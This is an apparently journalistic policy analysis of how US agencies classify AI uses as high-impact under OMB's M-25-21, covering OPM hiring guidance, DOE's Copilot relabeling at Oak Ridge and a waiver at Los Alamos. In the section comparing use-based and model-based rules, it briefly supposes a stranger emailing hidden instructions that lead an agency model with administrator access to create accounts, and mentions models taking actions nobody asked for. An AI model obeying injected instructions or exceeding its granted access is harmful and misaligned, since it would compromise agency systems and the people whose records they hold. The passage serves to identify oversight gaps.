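| What the AI does | Does OPM consider it presumed high-impact? | Generally not high-impact if | High-impact if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts position descriptions and job announcements | Possibly | An official independently reviews, revises and adopts the draft | An official adopts it without substantive, documented review |
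| Drafts qualification requirements, crediting plans and interview questions | Possibly | The agency validates them against the job's actual duties before use | The agency doesn't perform and document that validation |
| Screens résumés and checks eligibility | Yes | An official decides from the underlying documents | Officials ratify the output without reviewing those documents |
| Recommends rejections or explains why candidates match | Yes | An official checks the reasons against the application and records an independent conclusion | The official's recorded reason only restates the AI's |
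| Rates, ranks or scores candidates | Yes | Each score traces to the crediting plan and the applicant's answers, and an official reviews and certifies the result | Nobody can trace the score or review how the AI produced it |
| Checks files before a job offer | Possibly | The AI only flags administrative problems, and staff verify them | The output influences a candidate's rating, ranking or eligibility |
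| Analyzes completed hiring | Possibly | No decision about an individual depends on the analysis | Depends on a new assessment, if someone reuses the analysis to decide about an individual |

By contrast, final hiring decisions, promotions, discipline and reassignments would usually remain high-impact, Federal News Network reports.

Kupor presumes that résumé screening and ranking are high-impact, and only then asks whether the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. An agency that decides the use isn't high-impact must document that finding for its chief AI officer. At least for hiring, Kupor rejects the literal reading of OMB's presumption, under which it applies only to AI that already serves as a principal basis.

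The memo also includes a template for that document, with blanks for the tool's name and the facts of the workflow, and boxes to tick for the result. An agency that uses the template commits to revisit the finding if the tool or workflow changes, or if an audit shows that the human review isn't working. M-25-21 doesn't require this in either case, so the agency would be accepting a stricter rule. But the template is optional, and it could make determinations more uniform without making them more accurate. Their accuracy depends largely on whether officials fill in the workflow blank with what their staff actually do.

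According to Kupor, a finding that a use is not high-impact "changes nothing else". Agencies must still verify, before deployment and periodically afterwards, that the AI applies veterans' preference correctly and that applicants with disabilities can use it. They must also protect applicants' data, keep each hiring action auditable, and preserve existing ways to challenge ineligibility findings. These duties overlap with the seven practices, but they don't include an independent review of an impact assessment or a general test of whether the tool picks good candidates.

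Another safeguard has weakened. OPM removed references to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures from its personnel regulations after the Justice Department concluded on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines were unlawful. The guidelines described how employers could check whether a selection method excluded some groups at much higher rates than others. Kupor says agencies may use AI to look for such patterns, but he doesn't require them to look.

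OPM judges each task mostly on its own, although an agency could use AI for several tasks together. AI could draft a job's qualifications, write the crediting plan and then rank applicants against it. An official would review each step, but AI would have shaped everything under review. Kupor relies on validation of the crediting plan to prevent this, which is sensible if the validators know the job well.

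Recruiters outside government have found this kind of influence hard to notice. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025. The recruiters said they had the final word, yet generative AI was defining job qualifications, writing interview rubrics and summarizing conversations with candidates. The sample is small, and interviews can't show how often the AI changed who got a job, but they suggest that an official's sincere belief that she decides independently is weak evidence for a determination.

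### A ranking of 1,000 applicants

In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 applications for a group of analyst jobs. An AI tool scores each application against the crediting plan and ranks them. A reviewer reads the top 50 in full and sends 10 names to the hiring manager, and the agency rejects everyone else.

OPM's argument works reasonably well for the 40 people whose applications the reviewer read and rejected, because she can explain each rejection from the file. She didn't read the applications of the 950 people below the cutoff. If one of them asked the agency why it had turned him down, the only specific reason it could give is that the AI ranked him 51st or lower. The ranking is therefore a principal basis for rejecting him, and probably the only one.

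The agency might reply that the crediting plan is the real basis and that the AI merely applied it. Kupor gives this reply some support when he writes that the plan and the application supply the justification if a score traces to the plan and the applicant's own responses, and an official can confirm it. The reply is convincing when the plan sets a mechanical rule. If the plan awards two points for each year of experience, an applicant with three years gets six points whether a person or the AI does the counting. The reply is much less convincing for a criterion such as "quality of leadership experience". Two careful people could score the same résumé differently, so the AI has to make a judgment that the plan doesn't contain.

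Kupor's conditions also support treating the ranking as high-impact. He requires the official to review "the entirety of the package" and decide on that basis, and the reviewer hasn't opened 950 of the packages. But he also says an official may review how the AI derived a score "in summary form", so an agency could treat a one-page summary of the scoring as a review of all 1,000 applicants. That would be a poor reading, since Kupor lists the conditions together, not as alternatives, but the wording allows it.

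Reading every application would solve the problem but take much longer. At 10 minutes each, the top 50 take a little over eight hours. The other 950 take about 158 hours, or four weeks of full-time work for one person.

Reading only the top 50 also hides the tool's most serious mistakes. Suppose an expert who read all 1,000 applications would agree with 40 of the AI's top 50 but replace the other 10 with people the AI ranked lower. The reviewer could reject the 10 weak candidates in her pile, but she wouldn't find the 10 stronger ones because she never reads their applications. The agency would lose a fifth of its best applicants, even though her notes would show careful, independent judgment, including disagreement with the AI.

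If the reviewer read a random sample of 50 of the 950 rejected applications, she would have about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one of the 10 missing candidates. With 200, the chance would be about 91 percent. Kupor calls for sampling when AI screens résumés against minimum qualifications, with particular attention to findings that would remove an applicant. Sampling would show whether the ranking was reliable, but the AI's score would still be the reason for rejecting everyone outside the sample.

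Some errors of this kind follow a pattern. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they wrote themselves, even when the content is equally good. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. A reviewer who saw only the top 50 résumés would find them well written and might conclude that the tool was working. To detect the preference, the agency would have to compare them with lower-ranked résumés or test the tool on matched pairs.

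The ranking could still be better than what it replaces. An agency with 1,000 applications and no AI also has to narrow them down, and Menchaca points out that a personnel specialist without expertise in the job can miss what an expert would notice, just as an AI can. That is a good reason to consider using the tool, but it doesn't affect whether the tool is high-impact, because OMB's definition depends on the role of the AI's output, not on whether a person would have done worse. The agency could classify the tool as high-impact, test the ranking and use it.

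### The Center for Democracy & Technology's response

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the memo is generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions for working through the rules. He objects to the "principal basis" reasoning, which he also sees in other agencies' inventories. He said an agency may still decide that a tool isn't high-impact even when the tool can strongly affect an outcome.

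He called the evaluation of applicants the "most striking example". AI can assess a candidate, write summaries and make recommendations that "pretty logically will have a pretty big bearing on an employment decision". Under OPM's reading, the agency generally wouldn't have to apply the minimum practices. He added that calling a tool high-impact doesn't mean an agency shouldn't use it, as Kupor also says in the memo.

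Anex-Ries is right that AI can influence hiring decisions without being labeled high-impact, though OMB created much of this gap by choosing the words "principal basis". His summary makes OPM's position sound looser than it is, because Kupor would apply the high-impact practices whenever officials merely ratify what the AI produces. The public may not find out when this happens, because they may see only a short summary of the determination, which could describe a careful review even if none took place.

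OPM plans to include AI in its oversight of the hiring it delegates to agencies. Those reviews could compare what an agency wrote with what its staff did, for example by checking how long officials kept each application open. But OPM is also urging the same agencies to adopt AI without waiting for OPM's new tools, so it has some interest in finding that the reviews work.

### Whether agencies have enough reviewers

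OPM's argument assumes that officials have time to read the record. At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wants AI tools to do the work and report back.

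Rojas was speaking about AI tools and agents in general, not about hiring, and he doesn't speak for every agency. At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop. Rojas would let agents run without a person only if they had minimal privileges and the agency had a strong risk management framework and continuous monitoring. But his department's auditors found that the department had not put M-25-21's minimum practices in place by the April deadline.

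If Rojas is right about staffing, OPM's reading should lead to more high-impact findings. An office without enough people to read applications can't claim that its officials independently justify each decision, so it would have to apply the minimum practices or seek a waiver. Yet short staffing is one of the main reasons to buy a screening tool, so the offices most likely to want the tool may be the least able to meet OPM's conditions for leaving it untested. They would also have little time to do the testing, which gives them a reason to overstate how thorough their reviews are.

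More direct evidence about personnel offices comes from expert opinion, not measurements. Menchaca and Jenny Mattingley of the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, told Federal News Network they were concerned about these offices' staffing and capacity to take on new tools. Menchaca expects résumé screening and candidate assessment to be the hardest part of the guidance because agencies already struggle to involve subject-matter experts. Mattingley wants agencies to pilot and evaluate the tools before using them at scale.

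Staff may also get worse at reviewing as they rely on AI more. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed described a loss of skill, especially among junior staff, and reported only marginal gains in efficiency. If the same happens in federal offices, an official who can independently judge an application this year might find it harder in three years, even with enough time.

Tech Force, a program that recruits technology workers for two-year government jobs, may provide an early test. About 25,000 people registered interest in roughly 1,000 positions, according to Electronic Specifier's *US draws 25,000 applicants for Trump's Tech Force AI hiring drive*. A week after Kupor's memo, officials said AI agents would interview some Tech Force applicants through a platform called CodeSignal. The agents ask standardized questions, then record and summarize the answers for hiring managers,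 according to CBS News' *AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*.

Kupor's table covers the drafting of interview questions but has no entry for AI that conducts the interview. By his reasoning, this use would probably be high-impact if managers read only the summaries before deciding, but not if they listened to the recordings. A hypothetical 5,000 half-hour interviews would produce 2,500 hours of audio, more than one person could hear in a year of full-time work. CBS News calls the project a pilot, so it may be exempt from the minimum practices even if it is high-impact. It is unclear whether a chief AI officer has certified it, or whether applicants can ask for a human interviewer.

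## General-purpose assistants and the Copilot reclassification at Oak Ridge

OPM could sort hiring tools task by task because it knew the tasks in advance. Agencies also buy AI that has no fixed task. An employee might use an office assistant such as Microsoft's Copilot to summarize a meeting and then to comment on a grant application. Government Executive reports that 102 uses in the 2025 inventory run on some version of Copilot. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said more than three quarters of the large agencies reported deploying at least one major chatbot that year, according to FedScoop.

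In April 2026 DOE relabeled two such uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot for Microsoft 365 and Copilot Studio, from high-impact to not high-impact. After that, the seven practices, including testing, no longer applied to either. The change is easier to defend for Copilot for Microsoft 365, an office assistant, than for Copilot Studio, which staff use to build agents.

### Why the rules classify uses

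High-impact status applies to a particular use of AI rather than to a model. In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies to consider the AI's "specific output and its potential risks" when they apply the definition of high-impact AI. In its inventory instructions, OMB defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to serve the agency's mission.

OMB wants uses classified so that risk management for AI is "proportionate to the anticipated risk from its intended use". It also tells agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks, so an agency where 40 offices draft memos with the same assistant doesn't need 40 separate reviews.

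This works well when somebody has decided what a tool is for. A model that analyzes breast scans has an obvious intended use, but a general-purpose assistant may have hundreds, and staff will think of many of them after the agency has bought it.

### What DOE changed

DOE had listed both Oak Ridge uses as deployed and high-impact, but changed both to not high-impact in the inventory it posted in April. FedScoop, which reported the change, gives no reason for it, and DOE did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

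FedScoop describes the pair as "the two deployed high-impact use cases" at the department. If so, DOE had no deployed use that it considered high-impact after the relabeling. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' unofficial register built from OMB's data, lists 29 high-impact uses among DOE's 340. It isn't clear whether the 29 include the Oak Ridge pair, but at least 27 would not have been fully deployed, so DOE would not have had to answer OMB's nine risk management questions about those uses.

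FedScoop reports only that the new label is "not high-impact", which doesn't show whether DOE wrote a determination. DOE may not have needed one for the products themselves, since none of OMB's 15 presumed high-impact categories describes an office assistant or a tool for building agents.

The original labels may have been too cautious. Someone at Oak Ridge might have applied them because staff would use Copilot with sensitive documents, and OMB's definition protects information that the government has marked as sensitive. But a use involving such information is high-impact only if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects that information. An employee who asks Copilot to shorten a sensitive report, and then checks the result, has probably not met that test.

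The same reasoning works for Copilot Studio only if DOE knew what Oak Ridge's agents did. If staff had built only agents that answer questions about manuals, the new label was right in April, but it could become wrong once someone built a different kind of agent.

### From an assistant to an agent

An employee using Copilot for Microsoft 365 typically asks for a draft or summary and then decides what to do with it. In Copilot Studio, an employee builds an agent by writing its instructions, choosing the documents it can search and connecting it to other software. The employee can also share the agent with colleagues and set it to start on its own, for example when an email arrives. The agent might then send messages or change records without anyone reading each output first.

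The two products overlap. Slides by Microsoft's Babayan and Jordan (2026) on Idaho National Laboratory's website place Copilot, the ordinary assistant, on the same scale as Copilot Studio and a service for developers. The scale ranks ways to build agents from simple to advanced. Babayan and Jordan also describe an arrangement in which "agents run entire business processes and workflows" while people set the direction and check in as needed. The slides are a vendor's pitch, so they indicate what Microsoft expects customers to do with these products but don't show that any laboratory works this way.

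An inventory entry called "Copilot Studio" names a product instead of a specific scenario. Suppose laboratory staff build 30 agents with it. Twenty-nine answer questions about travel rules, and one tells technicians which hazardous chemicals they can safely store together. The chemical agent is a separate use under OMB's definition, and OMB presumes AI for the safety of hazardous chemicals to be high-impact. The other 29 are not high-impact. But someone who read only the product's entry would see one tool with one label, and OMB's form has no field for how many agents staff have built or what those agents can do.

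DOE's own chatbot has grown in a similar way. The department introduced EnerGPT in 2024 and has since expanded it into Joulix, a suite with 21,000 users across the department and its national laboratories, according to MeriTalk's *DOE's AI Tools Could Deliver $74M in Annual Savings*. Joulix includes applications for particular business functions, including human resources. Whether a human resources application is high-impact depends on what it does, and the suite's name doesn't show that. An application that explains the leave policy would not be high-impact, but one that recommends employees for promotion would fall in a category presumed to be high-impact.

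### One model with three jobs

In an invented example, an agency that pays disability benefits licenses one language model. Staff throughout the agency use it to draft memos. The appeals office uses it to sort appeals of rejected claims. The IT office gives it an administrator's login so it can create staff accounts, reset passwords and change who can open which files.

| Use | Does it fall in a presumed category? | Is the output a principal basis for a decision or action? | Likely classification |
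|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting memos | No | Usually not, because the author decides what the memo says | Not high-impact |
| Sorting benefit appeals | Yes, under decisions on critical benefits | Yes, if the sorting largely determines which appeals staff hear first or how they handle them | High-impact, unless an official documents otherwise |
| Administering staff accounts | Probably not | Yes, when the agent makes the change itself | High-impact if the effect on sensitive information or another protected interest is significant |

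The accounts are the hardest to classify. One of the categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact covers control of access to "government facilities", but that most naturally means buildings. Another covers control of access to IT systems, but only systems that people use to get services or benefits. An agent that reset employees' passwords would not be in that category, though one that reset applicants' passwords probably would. The IT office therefore has to use the general definition.

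The "principal basis" test, which was hard to apply in hiring, is easier to apply here. If the agent grants someone access to a folder and nobody reviews the change, the agent's output is the only basis for the action. OPM's argument about independent review could apply if an IT worker checked and approved every change, but that would remove much of the reason for using an agent.

It is harder to decide whether the effect is significant. Resetting one clerk's password has no significant effect, but giving a contractor access to 50,000 applicants' medical records probably does. The same login allows both, so the answer depends on whether the official considers what the agent normally does or everything it could do. OMB refers to the "use or expected use" of AI, which suggests considering its normal work. An official could then conclude that an agent deployed to reset passwords is not high-impact,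 even though it can open every file in the agency.

Veterans Affairs seems to take a broader view of similar tools. The high-impact uses that Government Executive found in the department's inventory include a Forescout product that detects unusual behavior and, judging from its name, enforces security rules automatically. This suggests that at least one agency considers AI with power over its computer systems to be high-impact, though the department might classify an account agent differently.

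### When the job changes and the entry doesn't

Suppose the agency reports memo drafting in its inventory in December 2025, and the IT office connects the model to the account system in May 2026. The agency buys nothing new, and nobody updates the inventory.

Moving from memos to administrator accounts is plainly a "significant modification" under M-25-21. OMB defines the term as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions of its use, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The definition includes "significantly changing the context, scope, or intended purpose in which the AI is used".

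But OMB uses the term in only two requirements. An impact assessment must include plans for reassessing the AI after significant modifications, and the table of deadlines calls for agencies to report determinations and waivers to OMB 30 days after such modifications. Memo drafting was never high-impact, so it has no impact assessment, determination or waiver, and neither requirement applies to it. Agencies must also design ongoing monitoring to detect changes in "the context of use", but only for uses they already consider high-impact.

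The change would matter more if it had started in the appeals office. If an official had documented that the model was not high-impact because it only summarized appeals, and the office later used it to decide the order of appeals, the table of deadlines would require the agency to report to OMB within 30 days. The main text, however, requires such reports only on request.

The seven practices apply to a use whether or not it has an inventory entry, so if administering accounts is high-impact, the agency must still test the account agent before turning it on. By May the deadline for the seven practices has passed, so skipping the test would break the rules immediately unless the agent had a waiver or ran as a pilot. But M-25-21 doesn't require anyone to ask about classification when the IT office connects the model, and the next yearly inventory might be seven months away. OMB encourages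 agencies to update their inventories more often but doesn't generally require it.

DOE's reliance on self-reporting and purchase reviews leaves the same gap, since a new agent in Copilot Studio might not involve a purchase. In its compliance plan, DOE said it would give its offices a checklist for identifying high-impact uses when they plan AI projects, but a checklist helps only if employees recognize that they are creating something new. The department also said it would develop additional processes for uses that arise between inventories, but it is unclear whether it has done so.

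### Common commercial products

To leave Copilot untested, an agency might try the simpler argument that the rules don't cover it. M-25-21's definition of "AI system", taken from the Advancing American AI Act, excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The statute gives a word processor as an example, and Copilot for Microsoft 365 works inside Word.

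The argument fails because OMB wrote the duties around a different term, "AI". The memorandum applies to AI that agencies develop, use or acquire, and high-impact AI is "AI with an output" that meets the test. OMB takes its definition of AI from a separate law, which has no exception for commercial products. If a caseworker used an assistant built into a word processor to decide who qualified for housing, the seven practices would apply.

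M-25-21's section on scope also does not exclude these products, although OMB knew how to write such an exclusion. Its companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, does not cover AI embedded in widely available commercial products that have substantial purposes besides AI, as Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0-Era Requirements* (2025) explains.

The definition also does not exempt commercial products from the inventory. OMB tells agencies in its instructions that they cannot omit these products entirely, and it requires them to list AI uses even when the AI is embedded in another application. Agencies can report common uses in a shorter form, but they must still enter any high-impact use separately.

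The definition of "AI system" could still make a small difference, because OMB requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications to "an underlying AI system". A very literal reader could argue that this part of the impact assessment does not apply to AI embedded in a word processor, but the rest of the assessment and the other six practices would still apply.

Copilot Studio would have trouble qualifying for the exception under any reading. The statute expressly includes software "established primarily" for developing or implementing AI, which fairly describes a tool for building agents.

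The exclusion in M-25-22 may have a larger practical effect. If an agency renews an office suite that now includes an AI assistant and doesn't treat the renewal as an AI purchase, staff may never complete the steps that would prompt them to consider whether a use is high-impact.

### How the inventories classify assistants and coding tools

OMB's instructions for 2025 list 20 common kinds of AI use that an agency can report once for all its offices. They include drafting documents, searching agency information, generating code, managing security controls and prioritizing help-desk tickets. Agencies must report high-impact uses separately, so if a use appears only in this combined reporting, the agency does not consider it high-impact. Agencies treat most coding assistants and department-wide chatbots this way by default.

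The public learns little from small agencies' forms. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot separately for transcribing meetings, sorting emails and drafting documents, with between 1 and 100 licenses or users for each. The agency reports no covered uses beyond those of common commercial products. Listing Copilot separately for each job fits OMB's idea of a use better than a single entry would. But the form covers only whether the agency uses AI for that job, which product it uses and roughly how many people have it, and not what the product can access.

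This matters most for coding. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's form, *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025), gives GitHub Copilot as an example of a product for "generating code", although the commission reported no use of AI for that job. The category could include both a tool that suggests the next line while a programmer types and an agent that edits files, runs programs and submits the changes. The agent can do far more damage, but an agency could report both on the same line.

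The Department of Homeland Security has also used broad entries. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), an archived page from January 2025, has one entry for the commercial code generators that employees could use in their daily work, in many programming languages and "for a variety of tasks". When DHS announced its own chatbot, DHSChat, it said about 19,000 headquarters employees could use it for tasks as different as summarizing documents, writing code and entering data.

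The department's January 2026 inventory has a more specific entry, for a Palantir tool that helps staff debug code, query databases and analyze system metrics, FedScoop reports. The extra detail is useful because querying a database usually requires more access than writing code in a chat window. It isn't clear which risk label the department gave the tool, although FedScoop found that in the inventory the department often determined that uses presumed to be high-impact did not qualify.

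### Whether to classify uses or models

Classifying by use avoids a lot of pointless work. If Copilot itself were high-impact, agencies would have to apply the seven practices to all 102 uses that run on it, including those that only tidy up meeting notes. That would leave staff less time for the tools that affect veterans' medical care.

A rule based on models would also need a way to decide which models count. OMB could set a capability threshold but would have to keep revising it. Brookings warns that AI is developing so quickly that a pilot may be obsolete before an agency can expand it. A threshold would also miss simple systems that do serious harm. An old statistical formula that wrongly stops people's benefits matters more to them than an advanced model that drafts press releases. OMB's rules can cover the formula because they don't exempt any AI for being too simple.

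The main weakness of use-based rules is that somebody has to notice each new use. That was reasonable to expect when a new use normally meant a new project with a budget and a contract, but with Copilot Studio an employee can create a new use in an afternoon.

Reviewing each use separately can also miss risks that come from combining them. Suppose the agency's model reads incoming email to draft replies and also has the administrator's login. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to create an account, and the model might follow them. An official who reviewed only the email drafting would not see that the model can create accounts, and one who reviewed only the account work might not know that strangers can send it text. Some faults, such as a tendency to take actions nobody asked for, also belong to the model itself and can appear in every use.

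Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, has a different objection. She told FedScoop that it "can be really hard to tell" whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and that it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. Under that test, the rules would probably cover more assistants, including one that summarizes benefit appeals for an official to read. They would also cover much harmless drafting, and agencies would still have to notice when a use had changed.

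A more targeted fix would be to keep classifying by use but require a new decision whenever AI gains the power to change records, accounts or equipment. Agencies could do some of this through the authorization to operate, a security approval their information systems already need. They report on OMB's inventory form whether each use has one. But OMB treats that approval as separate from accepting the risks of an AI use, so security staff could approve the model's connection to the account system without anyone considering whether the new use was high-impact.

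This approach would let DOE keep the "not high-impact" label for ordinary use of Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge. For Copilot Studio, the department would leave alone agents that only answer questions. If an agent could change something, the department would classify it before staff turned it on.

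## The waiver at Los Alamos

DOE relabeled the two Copilot uses at Oak Ridge, so the seven practices no longer applied to them. The department recorded a formal waiver by its chief AI officer for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Very few agencies have disclosed waivers. This one is also puzzling because DOE had labeled the tool "not high-impact", so the waived requirement didn't apply to it.

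FedScoop found the entry in DOE's inventory in April 2026. The tool searches relevant documents for lessons learned, and the laboratory had already deployed it. DOE answered OMB's risk management questions about the tool, although OMB requires answers only for deployed uses that are high-impact. On independent review, the department's answer was "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB." (CAIO stands for chief AI officer.)

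### A waiver with nothing to waive

If a use isn't high-impact, the agency has no duty to review it, so a waiver has no effect. At least four things could explain why DOE recorded one anyway.

The most mundane explanation is a form-filling mistake. OMB's question about independent review was multiple choice, so DOE's sentence is probably a preset answer. Whoever completed the entry may have picked it as the closest option to "we didn't do this". In that case there might be no waiver, even though, according to the entry, DOE had reported one.

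DOE may instead have chosen to apply the practices to a tool that didn't need them, and used the waiver to record the one practice it skipped. OMB encourages agencies to manage risks beyond the minimum, and the completed answers fit this explanation.

A third possibility is that the tool used to be high-impact and DOE changed the label without clearing the old answers. This is less likely, because the only deployed uses DOE labeled high-impact before April were apparently the two at Oak Ridge.

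The last possibility is that DOE wanted the waiver as a precaution. A chief AI officer can decide at any time that a use is high-impact after all, and the waiver would then excuse Los Alamos from the independent review only. The lab would still have to test the tool, monitor it and do the rest of the impact assessment.

That could happen if staff came to depend on the tool for safety. Suppose the documents include reports of past accidents, and a team searches them before handling a dangerous material. If the tool missed a report and nobody looked further, someone could get hurt. It isn't clear whether anyone at Los Alamos uses the tool this way.

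### What independent review adds

The waived requirement is modest, because the reviewer works inside the agency and can comment on the impact assessment but cannot block the system.

The review matters more when an agency is also waiving another requirement. OMB tells agencies to refer to any relevant waivers in the impact assessment, so an independent reviewer would normally learn of a waiver, such as one for testing, and could object before anyone signed. Nothing in M-25-21 prevents a chief AI officer from waiving the review as well, in which case the agency loses that check.

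### The two grounds

A chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would, on balance, make people less safe or put their rights at greater risk, or if following it would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The first ground makes sense where a safeguard could backfire. In M-24-10, OMB warned agencies about the risks of consulting the public on tools for fraud prevention and law enforcement. A lending agency that invited detailed comments on how its software detects false applications might teach people how to evade it.

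The second ground is harder to interpret because OMB doesn't define "unacceptable", "impediment" or "critical", or say what must cause the impediment. Suppose the lending agency from the earlier examples reaches the April 2026 deadline without having tested its loan agent. Testing would take two people three weeks, which would impede very little. But the agency must switch the agent off until the testing is done, and that might delay thousands of loans. A strict reader would consider only the work of testing and refuse the waiver. Counting the shutdown as well could justify a waiver for almost any important system whose owner was late.

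Neither ground easily fits the Los Alamos tool, since having one more employee read an assessment seems unlikely to make anyone less safe or seriously disrupt the laboratory. Perhaps the documents are so sensitive that few people may see them, or perhaps nobody qualified was available. DOE should have published its reason, since OMB told agencies to post a summary and justification of each waiver by 3 April 2026. DOE's inventory page links to two spreadsheets and has no separate waiver summary, though the department may have posted one elsewhere.

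### From the risk assessment to the yearly certification

The risk assessment behind a waiver has to cover the particular system in the setting where the agency will use it, so a general finding that search tools are safe would not be enough. The assessment is weaker when the officer wants to waive testing, because the test would have supplied much of the evidence. The officer then has to judge the danger of skipping the test without knowing how the system performs.

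The ban on delegation is meant to keep the decision with someone senior. At large agencies, the chief AI officer must be a senior executive or the equivalent. For smaller agencies, OMB lowered the minimum from Grade 15, the top of the regular civil service scale, to Grade 14.

The 30-day report to OMB must cover the waiver's scope, justification and supporting evidence. The officer must certify the waiver every year and reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly, and can revoke it at any time.

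When an agency withholds uses from its public inventory, it has to publish only how many of them have a waiver and how many requirements it waived for each. A reader could therefore learn that an agency had excused an unnamed system from six practices, but not what the system does.

M-25-21 lets an officer waive "the requirements in this section", and that section also contains the duties to track waivers and report them to OMB. Read literally, the text would let an officer waive the duty to report the waiver. This is almost certainly a drafting error, because the paragraph's heading mentions only the minimum practices, and OMB limited waivers to those practices in its later reporting instructions.

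### What the procedure leaves out

Nobody outside the agency has to approve a waiver. OMB receives the evidence and can ask questions, but M-25-21 does not give it explicit power to cancel a waiver. The main check is therefore public disclosure, which works only if agencies post their summaries and people read them.

Waivers also have no end date, so an officer could certify the same one every year for a decade. OMB doesn't make clear who should receive the certification, and its 2025 instructions provide a form for granting or revoking a waiver but none for renewing it. The deadline table at the end of M-25-21 lists yearly reports on waivers that agencies have "granted or revoked", which would not include a waiver that continued from the previous year.

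The agency doesn't have to replace a practice it waives. If the lending agency waived human review for rejected applicants, it would not have to offer them a second automated check or tell them about the waiver. An officer can waive "one or more" practices, with no upper limit.

Agencies must report any waiver granted after 3 April 2026 to OMB within 30 days, but OMB's instructions set no deadline for publishing it.

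### Extensions under M-24-10

Waivers under M-24-10 could be granted on the same grounds and didn't need OMB's approval either, but the reporting requirements were stricter. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required chief AI officers to recertify every active waiver by 1 December 2024 and send OMB a form for each waived use, in addition to the 30-day reports.

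M-24-10 also let agencies ask OMB to extend the deadline for a particular use by up to a year. In its request, an agency had to explain why it could not comply, what it was doing about the risks in the meantime, and how it would eventually meet the full set of practices. Agencies had to apply by 15 October 2024, and OMB would not renew an extension.

An extension had outside approval, an end date and interim protections, all of which a waiver lacks. It suited an agency that accepted a requirement but couldn't meet it in time, while a waiver suits one that thinks the requirement would do harm. M-25-21 removed extensions but gave agencies a year to prepare, up from about eight months under M-24-10. That was a reasonable exchange for agencies that used the time. Those that didn't now have a reason to stretch the second waiver ground to cover lateness, as in the loan agent example.

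### What agencies said they would do

In their autumn 2025 compliance plans, some agencies expected to issue no waivers, and the National Archives said it would reserve them for "exceptional circumstances". OMB doesn't use that phrase, so the Archives seems to have added its own condition, and how strict it is depends on what the Archives considers exceptional.

DOE's plan sets a different test. If the owner of a use is "unable to implement" the practices, the chief AI officer decides whether to grant a waiver or whether the department may have to stop the use. Inability isn't one of OMB's two grounds for a waiver. An owner might be unable to arrange an independent review because a colleague is on leave, even though the review would neither raise the overall risk nor obstruct critical operations. DOE's officer would still have to make one of OMB's two findings, but the plan could lead staff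 to treat a waiver as the normal next step when they can't finish the work.

### How many waivers agencies have disclosed

In April 2026, FedScoop reported that most agencies did not mention waivers in their inventories, and that a few listed them as a possibility but never used one. It called DOE "one of the only agencies with a waiver in use". There may be others, but Los Alamos was the only example it gave. The only publicly identifiable waiver therefore covers a tool that didn't need it. There is no public example of a chief AI officer using a waiver to keep running a system that the agency itself calls high-impact.

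It is unclear whether officers have granted any waivers since. According to Government Executive, OMB last updated its consolidated inventory on 14 April. AI Analytics rebuilt its unofficial register from OMB's file on 20 August and got the same totals as Government Executive, so the file probably had not changed much by then. A later waiver might appear on an agency's own website, or only in a report to OMB.

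### Whether the other ways out are easier

One explanation for the low number of waivers is that agencies don't need them, because officials can get more relief from the requirements with less work by another route. The table compares what each route involves once someone has chosen it.

| | Waiver | Determination that a use is not high-impact | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment required first | Yes | No | No |
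| Report to OMB within 30 days of the decision | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly renewal | Yes | No | No, but the pilot must be short |
| Reassessment if the use changes | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| Practices that no longer apply | Only those the officer names | All seven | All seven, except where practicable |

The last row matters most. Suppose the lending agency wants to go three years without collecting public comments on its loan agent. A waiver would require a risk assessment, a written decision, a report to OMB, a public summary and at least two yearly certifications, and the agency would still have to follow the other six practices. A determination would require one document and a public summary, and none of the seven practices would apply.

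The Department of Energy (2025) makes pilots of its own generative AI easier still by allowing certain limited high-impact pilots to proceed once the chief AI officer certifies them through an "expedited review process". An officer who wants to approve a tool quickly has little reason to write a waiver if the tool could qualify as one of these pilots.

Agencies recorded 110 determinations, by FedScoop's count, and a single waiver, at Los Alamos, which fits this explanation. But a determination is supposed to be for systems that don't meet the definition, and only systems that meet it need a waiver. If agencies had classified all 110 correctly, the two figures wouldn't be evidence of which route was more convenient. AI Analytics counts 440 pilots in the inventory, but its published totals don't show how many are high-impact, and agencies don't have to publish their certifications.

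Comparing the two years would be a better test. Under the 2024 guidance, M-24-10, agencies had to send OMB a form for every determination as well as every waiver. If agencies choose between the two based on paperwork, determinations should have become more common relative to waivers after M-25-21 reduced the paperwork for determinations. Checking this would require a count of the waivers granted under M-24-10, and no public count appears to exist.

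### Other reasons for the low number

Restraint probably explains part of the lack of waivers. Labor planned none and said it had stopped the uses that fell short of the required practices, as an agency that took the rules seriously would. Compliance also explains part of it, because an agency that has followed the practices, as Veterans Affairs says it has, doesn't need a waiver.

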